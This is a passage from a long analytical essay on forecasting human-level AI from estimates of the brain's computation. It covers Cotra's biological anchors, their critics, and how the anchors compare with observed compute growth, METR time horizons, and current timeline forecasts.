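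To do so, the Chinchilla formula suggests it would need about 260 million parameters and 8 billion data points, eight times as many as the person had. But the formula can't really apply to the brain. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 30 times as many parameters as this network and trained on 1,800 times as many tokens, yet nobody thinks it is the equal of a person. Forethought acknowledges that the brain may follow a completely different scaling law, which is why its range for this item is so wide.

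There is also little historical evidence for gains of this size. Forethought cites an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and it knows of no improvement that is much larger. That finding is about reaching a fixed level of ability with less compute, whereas Forethought's range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is about getting more ability from the same compute. Forethought expects much less room to reduce compute at a fixed level. If that is right, the full range overstates how far the compute needed for human-level AI could fall.

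Forethought converts orders of magnitude into years to forecast how far AI could improve after reaching human level. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each order of magnitude equals about a year of progress at that pace. Replacing 5 orders of magnitude with 2.7 removes a little over two years of progress, while the uncertainty about how far people are from the limit spans six years.

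## Building a compute forecast on the brain

Forethought's estimate of how much software could still improve concerns what could happen after AI matches people, but forecasters also need to know when AI will match people. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to use the brain to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. The draft report defines TAI as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as before. Cotra treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress, according to *grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the report.

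### Cotra's anchors

The method has four steps:

- Choose several biological quantities (the anchors) and convert each into the training compute that transformative AI would take with the algorithms of 2020.
- Give each anchor a probability.
- Project how much effective compute the largest training run will have each year, from trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms.
- Add up, for each year, the probability that the available compute exceeds the requirement.

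| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, plus an allowance for worse technology | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The model has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 10% |
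| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after hours or days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Even the evolution anchor is too low | Not estimated | 10% |

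For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP by 1,000, partly because AI models needed far more data than a person and partly because babies may be born with useful priors. Companies could afford the low end of the resulting range in 2020, but none had built transformative AI. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, roughly what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

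For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode's, which she put at 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP every second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds of evolution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mistakenly gives this total as 10^45. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* quotes it correctly but argues from the calories available to animals that the total can't exceed 2×10^40.

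Cotra gave a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. One of her reasons is that machine learning had already been far more efficient than evolution on some tasks. AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than all the world's nervous systems perform in one second. If AI developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

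For the genome anchor to hold, developers would have to find a compact recipe for a brain, as evolution did. Cotra doubted they could do this quickly. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a person's, and she calculated that if the genome were the right guide, training a small mouse-like model to learn new video games would have cost only a little over $2 million in 2020, but nobody had trained such a model.

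The cumulative weight, counted from the top of the table, passes 50% in the medium-horizon row, so her central requirement is close to 3×10^34 FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using the medium-horizon anchor alone would barely change the forecast.

### Most of the requirement is data

The three neural-network anchors differ only in their horizon, which is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts the next word can compare its guess with the real word immediately. A model that runs a company might have to wait a year to find out whether its plan worked. Cotra measured the horizon in seconds of experience at human speed and calculated

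training FLOP = F × H × K × P^a,

where F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, H is the horizon, and P is the number of parameters. The last part, K × P^a, is the number of horizons' worth of experience that a model of that size needs.

She set F at 10^16 FLOP/s and P at about 3×10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. In a worked example, she used K = 1,700 and a = 0.8. With a horizon of a year, or 3.2×10^7 seconds, these values give

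10^16 × 3.2×10^7 × 1,700 × (3×10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2×10^38 FLOP,

close to her long-horizon median of 10^38. She used a range for each input, so single values don't reproduce every median this well. For the short horizon, the same sum comes out about 20 times too high.

Dividing the medium-horizon median by 10^16 FLOP/s gives 3×10^18 seconds of required experience, or three billion human lifetimes of 32 years each. Even the short-horizon model needs a million lifetimes. If the same network could learn from one lifetime, training it would take only 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of what Grok 4 took. Cotra's forecast is therefore mainly about data efficiency, although she expresses it in FLOP.

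Cotra also based her case for a long horizon on human data efficiency. Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts all the parameters slightly after each batch of examples. She estimated that a person would need about 3,000 years to read the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 trained on, yet the model was much less useful than a person in almost any job. She thought a single transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She also thought researchers probably couldn't design such a learning method by hand, so they would have to train a model until it developed its own, a process called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar with animals, whose generations lasted months or years, so testing each new learner might take as long.

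On this argument, because people learn so efficiently, human-level AI would take more compute to train, since developers would have to repeat some of evolution's work. But Cotra also listed ways to shorten the horizon. Adults praise a child for brushing her teeth instead of waiting years to see whether she gets cavities, and people could give a model early feedback in the same way. Long decisions may also break down into short steps of reasoning that a model can learn one at a time.

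A real job needs both quick skills and slow ones, so the average horizon depends on the mix. Cotra considered a mix in which a fixed fraction of the training data teaches the quickest skills, the same fraction of what remains teaches skills that take ten times as long, and so on from one second up to 32 years. She calculated that the average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Training takes about 150,000 times as much computation in the second case. Nobody had measured this fraction for a transformative task, and Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

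### Kidneys, leaves and chips

Cotra also allowed for the possibility that engineers would build something less efficient than a brain. She relied partly on a short investigation by Paul Christiano that compared human technologies with their natural counterparts, including dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the V100 chip with the brain. *Open Thread 422* (2026), another Astral Codex Ten post, quotes her report as putting the difference at "~2.5 OOM worse" (orders of magnitude), give or take one.

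According to Open Philanthropy, a V100 GPU performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. It draws about 300 watts, so it does around 3×10^11 FLOP per joule. The brain does 5×10^13 FLOP per joule on Carlsmith's central estimate, which makes the chip about 150 times less efficient, or 2.2 orders of magnitude.

According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten review, Cotra combined the 2.5 figure with a comparison between AI systems and animals with similar computing power. DeepMind's StarCraft program had about as much computing power as a honeybee and seemed to her about equally impressive. The reviewer didn't understand how to compare the two, since bees don't play StarCraft. After weighing both comparisons, Cotra assumed that AI would need ten times the brain's computation, which raised the estimate from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

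This tenfold penalty affects the anchors differently:

- In the neural-network anchors, a model that does ten times as much computation also has ten times as many parameters, and needs 10^0.8, or about six, times as much data. Training compute therefore rises about 60-fold, which Cotra rounds to two orders of magnitude.
- In the genome anchor, the number of parameters is fixed, so training compute rises only tenfold.
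- Cotra raised the lifetime anchor by three orders of magnitude, partly because she thought training was more like manufacturing an organ than running it. Christiano had found that human technology was roughly three to five orders of magnitude worse than nature at manufacturing, but only one to three worse in energy use.
- She left the median of the evolution anchor unchanged.

David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in *Open Thread 422*, objected in 2026 that most of the comparisons had little to do with learning algorithms in 2020. He argued that they would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

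He is right about kidneys and leaves. The efficiency gap between chips and the brain has narrowed because chips have improved, and the B200 is now only 11 times less efficient than the brain. But an engineer could double a chip's FLOP per joule without changing what a network learns from each operation.

The method also assumes that algorithms improve every year. Suppose they were 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain in 2020 and then became three times as efficient each year. By 2026 they would have improved about 730-fold, more than enough to close the gap. But a forecaster who compared dialysis machines with kidneys again in 2026 would find the machines just as far behind as before, so the comparison can't be measuring the efficiency of algorithms.

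The objection removes the evidence for Cotra's penalty without showing whether the true figure is higher or lower. It doesn't affect her assumptions about data, which account for far more of the total. She based those on the performance of real machine-learning systems.

### From FLOP to years

At a constant growth rate, the wait in years is the logarithm of the shortfall in effective compute divided by the logarithm of yearly growth. The largest training runs in 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives two growth rates, 3.6-fold a year for the forecasts and 10.7-fold for what actually happened. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP, slightly above the medium-horizon median, is 12 orders of magnitude away from the 2020 figure. Crossing them takes

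12 ÷ log10(3.6) = 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years

at the slower rate, and 12 ÷ 1.029 ≈ 12 years at the faster one.

| Anchor | Orders of magnitude above 10^23 FLOP | Years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth | Years from 2020 at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 10.5 | 19 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 15 | 27 | 15 |
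| Evolution | 18 | 32 | 17 |

Twenty-two years from 2020 is 2042, but Cotra's headline date was in the 2050s. She expected growth in spending to slow eventually and algorithms to have only limited room for improvement, whereas the formula assumes growth never slows.

An error of three orders of magnitude in the anchor, the size of Cotra's entire adjustment to the lifetime anchor, moves the date by about five years at the slower rate and about three at the faster one. Removing the tenfold penalty from the neural-network anchors would bring the date forward by about three years or a little under two. If Cotra had applied the full 2.5 orders of magnitude instead of one, the date would be five years later, or a little under three. Schneider-Joseph's objection therefore matters, but it can't move the forecast by decades.

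*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also argues that the choice of horizon matters little compared with the speed of algorithmic progress. That is true of small changes, but a forecaster who is unsure about the horizon can't ignore it just because growth is exponential. The short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes nearly 13 years to cover at the slower growth rate. Switching to the faster rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by only about ten years.

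### Four forecasts from the same gap

Cotra assumed that developers would need enormous amounts of computation to make up for AI's poor data efficiency. Other writers start from the same premise and reach very different forecasts.

Steven Byrnes expects one gaming chip to be enough even to train a human-level AI, mainly because his estimate of the brain's computation is low. A commenter on the LessWrong post about teenage drivers and self-driving cars objects that training on one chip might take years or decades. That seems about right if the machine needs as much computation as a brain does while growing up. If the brain's lifetime total is 10^22 FLOP, the low end of Carlsmith's range, a chip doing an assumed 10^14 useful FLOP per second would need about three years. At his central estimate of 10^24 FLOP, it would need over 300 years.

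A company with 1,000 such chips could finish the smaller training run in just over a day, if the work divided evenly among them. So even if Byrnes is right about the hardware, large companies would have an advantage at first. But once others knew the method, it would be very hard to stop them from using it.

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks human-level AI is far away because nobody knows how to close the gap. Bouchard argues that developers can't make up for slow learning with more data, since many skills have no large collection of examples. Psychotherapists, for example, rarely record their sessions. Jobs also change, and a system that needs thousands of examples of each change will always be behind. Bouchard put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2032 at well below one in a thousand.

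That is far more confidence than the argument supports. It gives good reasons to think that current methods won't be enough for every job, but a probability that low also requires confidence that nobody will find a better method in the meantime, and the gap can't justify that confidence.

The LessWrong post, which mostly considers extensions of known methods, concludes that training and running a model that closes the gap will each take more computation than the largest AI systems use now. On this view, forecasters should keep tracking the supply of chips, because better algorithms will mostly create new uses for them.

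In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel questions whether AI companies need to close the gap to automate much office work. Many tasks are common enough for a company to collect examples and train a model on them. The company can spread the cost over every copy of the model. Suppose it spends $1 billion to teach a model a job, and copies of the model do the work of 100,000 people. The training would cost $10,000 for each worker replaced, much less than a university degree.

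This challenges Cotra's assumption that a single transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She accepted that short-horizon models could automate a good deal of work, such as customer service, but thought that transforming the economy would take a model that could take on unfamiliar jobs. Patel also recognises that many jobs, including software engineering, involve problems far from anything in the training data, and he bets that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than today. He says AI companies hope to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of data efficiency. He leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do this.

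The table shows what each view implies, including some consequences its author has not claimed.

| View | When human-level AI arrives | How it improves afterwards | Who could train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | When someone discovers the brain's method, with little or no wait for chips | Potentially very fast, since data centres would already have far more computing power than one copy needs | Large companies at first, then almost anyone who knows the method |
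| Bouchard | Probably not for decades, and only after a discovery | Unclear until someone knows what the discovery is | Unclear for the same reason |
| LessWrong post | When developers have combined partly known methods and have enough computation | More gradually, because most gains in data efficiency use more computation | The owners of the largest data centres |
| Patel | Much office work first, and human-like learning later | Slowly in unfamiliar work, unless automated researchers close the gap | Companies that can pay for expert data, with competitors a few months behind |

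The last entry follows from Patel's view that better data has driven most recent progress. A competitor can ask another company's model questions and train on the answers, but it can't copy the company's unpublished training methods this way. He thinks this helps explain an Epoch AI finding that openly available models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

Differences in the last column lead to very different training costs. If a chip delivers 10^15 useful FLOP per second and costs $11,000 a year, including electricity, a dollar buys about 3×10^18 FLOP. At that price, a brain-sized network that could learn from one lifetime of experience would cost about $3 million to train, which many universities could afford. The lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP would cost about $3 billion. The short-horizon anchor would cost over $3 trillion, and the medium-horizon anchor about $10 quadrillion,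 or almost a century of the world's economic output. These costs are based on 2020 algorithms, so later improvements would lower them.

### Waiting for chips and waiting for ideas

The LessWrong post originally described Byrnes and Bouchard as reaching nearly opposite conclusions, but Byrnes objected that their views sounded very compatible. Both think current algorithms lack something fundamental, and both could be right about the gap. They disagree about how soon someone will find what is missing, and neither can infer that from the size of the gap.

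A forecaster therefore has to estimate two dates. The first is when enough computation will be available for existing methods to reach human level, if they can reach it at all. The second is when someone will have both discovered a more efficient method and obtained enough computation to use it. Human-level AI arrives on the earlier date.

Suppose existing methods could reach human level with 10^30 FLOP, an amount that training runs would reach in a little under five years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Suppose also that a method as data-efficient as the brain would need only 10^25 FLOP, which developers already have.

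| Time until someone finds the better method | Arrival if existing methods can work | Arrival if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 30 years | 5 years | 30 years |

The data gap is the same in every row and affects the date only if the discovery comes first or if existing methods can't work. Making the gap a thousand times larger wouldn't change any of these dates, because there is already enough compute to use the better method.

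Eliezer Yudkowsky used similar reasoning against Cotra's forecast. As *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, he expected researchers to search hard for a better method if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s. AI could therefore arrive early either because deep learning worked sooner than Cotra expected or because another method replaced it. The argument is valid, but a replacement brings the date forward only if researchers find it in time.

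The size of the gap is more useful for predicting what happens after a discovery. If people learn from 100,000 times less text than a language model, a method that matched them could let AI master many skills for which there are few examples. If the gap comes mostly from an unfair comparison, the same discovery would change much less. Cannell also used the brain's efficiency to predict what happens after AI reaches human level, but he considered energy rather than data and inferred that progress would be slow.

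A discovery could come into widespread use quickly. One commenter on the LessWrong post expects companies to scale up a working prototype to the size of their largest models within a year. He points out that training on problems whose answers a computer can check became central to every leading model during 2025. He also thinks scaling current methods will probably produce human-level AI without a breakthrough. But he thinks this AI would be slow to learn difficult new skills, so it wouldn't quickly lead to something far more capable.

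Estimating the time until the discovery is much harder. Cotra noted that researchers had used stochastic gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient, which suggests that the problem is hard. As a crude rule, a search that has gone on for T years has about an even chance of succeeding within another T. If the search began with the rise of deep learning around 2012, that gives even odds by about 2040. But far more people now work on the problem, so it may be better to count researcher-years. If the total number of researcher-years doubles every four years, the same rule gives even odds by 2030. The rule assumes that somebody will eventually solve the problem, and the brain is the best reason to think so.

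## Checking brain-based forecasts against what happened

Forecasters have based AI timelines on the brain for almost 40 years, so some of their dates have passed. In 1988, Moravec predicted human-level machines by 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is about three years away. Cotra's anchors can be checked earlier because each one is an amount of training compute, and developers pass the smallest amounts first.

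### Training runs pass the lifetime figure

OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about 2×10^25 to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Between the two, training runs passed 10^24 FLOP, the central estimate of the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up. If that much computation were enough for human-level AI with the methods of the time, GPT-4 should have reached human level, since its training used about 20 times that much.

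GPT-3 could continue a passage fluently and copy a pattern from a few examples, but it often contradicted itself within a page. GPT-4 could write working programs, and OpenAI reported that it scored in around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Neither could do a lawyer's or a programmer's whole job, and neither learned anything lasting from its conversations. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long human programmers take on software tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model between the two, and 4 minutes for GPT-4.

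The brain's lifetime total could be as high as 10^26 FLOP, which is more than GPT-4's training used. Grok 4 passed that figure in 2025 with about 5×10^26 FLOP, and it couldn't replace a typical employee either. So for any value in Carlsmith's range, a lifetime's worth of computation wasn't enough with the methods developers were using. This doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim, because he expects a method nobody has found yet.

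Cotra had never expected the bare figure to be enough. Her lifetime anchor had a median of 10^28 FLOP using the algorithms of 2020, so testing it means converting Grok 4's training run into 2020 terms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, five years of progress multiplied each operation's value by 3^5, or 243:

5×10^26 × 243 ≈ 1.2×10^29 effective FLOP.

At the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, the answer would be only about 2×10^27. On the faster estimate, developers have passed the median of her adjusted lifetime anchor too. That doesn't rule the anchor out, because half of its probability lay above the median, but she gave it only a 5% weight, so losing it would hardly change her forecast. A much more important test comes at 10^31 effective FLOP, the median for her short-horizon anchor. The largest training runs would reach that level around 2028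 at recent growth rates.

### Why the dates moved

Cotra's 2020 forecast centered on the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) extended her method to include AI systems helping with AI research. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, including AI's help with research moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

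In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Effective compute had grown about twelvefold a year, while the original model assumed about 2.5-fold. The gap is smaller in Alexander's later summary, which lists growth of 10.7-fold a year against an expected 3.6-fold. Even so, the forecast was too low by a factor of about three each year, which compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years.

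Roughly three quarters of that error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra and Davidson expected 30% a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 200%. They were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. They ignored that companies would also train models for longer, which added a little to the error.

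Cotra took her rate mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. It halved about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark like this one but not yet for a transformative model. Her adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the amount by which she underestimated algorithmic progress, and the rest comes from the study's rate.

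Image classifiers were probably a poor basis for estimating algorithmic progress. Alexander cites later research in which the speed of progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Some improvements also do little for small models but much more for large ones. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory when a language model relates words to one another. A study of small networks would miss most of its benefit. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model.

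Alexander writes that correcting these growth rates makes Davidson's model predict AGI (artificial general intelligence) in 2030. Crox's own calculations show that the rates account for only part of the change.

| Version of Davidson's model | AI able to do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| Original settings, as Crox reports them | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
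| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Mean of Crox's aggressive, central and conservative scenarios | 2030 |

Davidson had assumed that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, a figure he based, as Cotra did, on biological anchors. Crox's lower requirement rests instead on a guess that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then used Davidson's estimate of the distance from there to full automation, which gave 2×10^32. He calls the change debatable and says that starting from 0.25% or 15% would shift the result substantially.

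The 2030 date therefore comes from a model with a new assumption, and no event has confirmed that date. One of the scenarios behind it, Crox's aggressive case, had AI able to do every economic task by the end of 2026. That scenario is nearly ruled out, because in November 2026 people were still directing most of the research even at the leading AI companies.

### The argument over the method

In 2021, Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's forecast, arguing that a machine would use computation too differently from a brain or evolution for either to indicate how much the machine would need. He also expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody in 1900 could have built a working aeroplane by spending more on the designs of the time, but by 1920 anyone with the knowledge could build one.

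Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors to put bounds on the date and didn't expect them to pinpoint it. The record so far is consistent with those bounds. Developers did need more than a lifetime's computation with existing methods, and nobody has come near the evolution anchor. But the two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about 31 years to cross at the growth rate Cotra expected and 17 years at the measured one. Someone planning in 2020 could therefore have learned very little about the next decade even from correct bounds. The lower bound would also fail if someone found a much more efficient way to learn.

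Two other critics came closer to identifying the actual mistake. A blogger called Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on just one or two parameters. His main target was Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, which turned out not to be the problem. He also mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing two years after Cotra, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also objected that her model was too confident because it treated important rates as single fixed numbers. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving by the date that Alexander estimates is today's typical forecast.

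Alexander partly defended Cotra in February 2026. He argued that she got the hard part right by predicting that progress would follow growth in effective compute, and that her forecast would have looked prescient if one or two growth rates had been corrected. He saw no change since 2020 big enough to count as the new method Yudkowsky expected.

So far, only the model's growth rates can be checked against what happened. The model uses the brain to estimate how much compute AGI takes, and nobody can check that estimate until AGI arrives. Alexander is impressed that the corrected model "matches the current vibes", but many of those vibes come from people looking at the same growth figures. If AGI arrives in 2030 after a training run of about 10^34 effective FLOP, Cotra's central anchor will have been a good guess. If the run takes only 10^30, the anchor will have been much too high, even though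 the corrected growth rates gave roughly the right date.

Alexander also thinks METR's measurements rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, since models have long been able to do tasks that take people seconds. This confuses the length of task a model can complete, which METR measures, with the delay before feedback in training, which is what Cotra means by horizon. Language models get almost immediate feedback in most of their training, and have gone on to complete tasks that take people hours. That suggests quick feedback may be better at teaching long tasks than Cotra feared, which would favour a lower estimate of the training compute required.

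In a reply on LessWrong, one writer disputes Alexander's claim that nothing fundamental changed, pointing to the reasoning models OpenAI introduced in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with at most about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the progress therefore came from a source that Cotra's model didn't track. Alexander thinks the gain was too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. One commenter adds that letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

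The LessWrong author also objects more broadly to estimating things nobody understands. If you multiply five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, some errors cancel and the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. That works for estimating the number of car dealerships, but it fails if one of the guesses has no connection with the thing being estimated. The author thinks an anchor based mostly on nematodes should have made readers suspicious of the others. Alexander's reply that the extreme anchors cancel out doesn't answer this, because it shows only that they did little harm to the average and gives no reason to trust the anchors in the middle.

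In the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky charges that Open Philanthropy let its 30-year forecast control which research it funded. A researcher who knew the organisation replied that bio anchors is a flawed way to forecast AI but better than every alternative. The researcher says the forecast came out too late mainly because it left out AI speeding up AI research. The timing doesn't fit that explanation, because effective compute was already growing at three times the expected rate between 2020 and 2025, when AI was contributing little to its own development.

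Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn therefore have the best record, since they doubted the parameter that turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s looked too late, but he gave no date to check, and reasoning models are at most a modest version of the new method he expected. His deeper objection, that we can't infer what a machine needs from the brain, will remain unresolved at least until someone builds human-level AI.

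### How far models have got without learning like people

Developers haven't yet achieved the human-like data efficiency that Cotra thought a transformative model would need, so progress since 2020 shows how much AI can do without it.

AI has improved a great deal on well-defined tasks. METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* discusses a later result of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Scores in mathematics rose sharply too. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on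 a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

AI has also started to speed up AI research. METR spent from August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, with access to unreleased models, internal data and staff. Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

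This is an important change, because in May Todd thought it was too early to tell (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes it as a sign that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI with little human help, may be less than a year away. Cotra, who now works at METR, says that on her reading of the report, Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

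Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmark index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since money also buys staff, data and experiments. Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, of up to 12 times faster work, but METR treats these as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

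Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and much less by completing projects alone. Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, but people supervised that work and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

AI models perform much worse on everyday work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own researchers' tasks. Models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would have predicted tasks of roughly nine hours at OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours at Google (41 times as long).

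Part of the discrepancy comes from whose time is measured. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. A company's own researchers are experts in its systems, so a task that takes them 16 minutes might take a capable newcomer more than two and a half hours. Adjusting for the full factor of ten reduces Naam's discrepancies to three- or fourfold. But much of an expert's speed presumably comes from learning on the job, which current models do badly, so a model starts each task more like the newcomer, apart from any notes it has been given.

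The benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is a poor measure of reliability. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, compared with 16 at 50%.

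Longer projects give people more chance to learn as they go. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested this kind of work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1% of extra speed, and most of their time goes into ideas that fail. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimised version. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, an improvement that would have cost around $3,750 in human labor. METR estimated that the models were better value than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300.

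We would expect that pattern if people learn more from their failed attempts than models do, though METR didn't test for this and newer models may do better. The evidence shows that AI can master a wide range of checkable work, and noticeably speed up its own development, while needing far more data than a person. It doesn't refute Cotra's assumption, which was about AI that transforms the whole economy, because the economy isn't yet growing ten times as fast.

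### What forecasters use now

The best-known current forecasts start from the performance of AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AI programmer needs. The group's milestone is an "Automated Coder", which exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

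In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and added two other measures, coding uplift (how much faster programmers work with AI) and revenue. In an earlier revenue calculation, the forecasters assumed that the leading companies earned about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and that this would grow 4.1-fold a year. Revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters acknowledge that no new industry has ever kept up such growth for so long, so they use revenue as one check among several.

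The group's revisions show how sensitive these forecasts are. In December 2025, a new version of its model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had, mostly because the group had changed the model and only partly because of new data. Within four months, the group had moved the dates earlier again. Naam's figures are another reason for caution. Closing the 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work would take about five doublings of task length, or 20 months if task lengths double every four months. But he finds that the lengths achieved at OpenAI grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026, so the delay could be considerably longer.

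The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for their judgement instead. Its expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record on other predictions.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Median or central date | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
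| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | A company would give up its human programmers before its AI | Mid-2028 | Time horizons |
| Crox's update of Davidson | AI able to do all economic tasks | 2030 | Compute growth and a guess at current automation |
| GATE, Epoch AI's economic model | AGI | 2034 | Compute growth and a requirement set as Cotra set hers |
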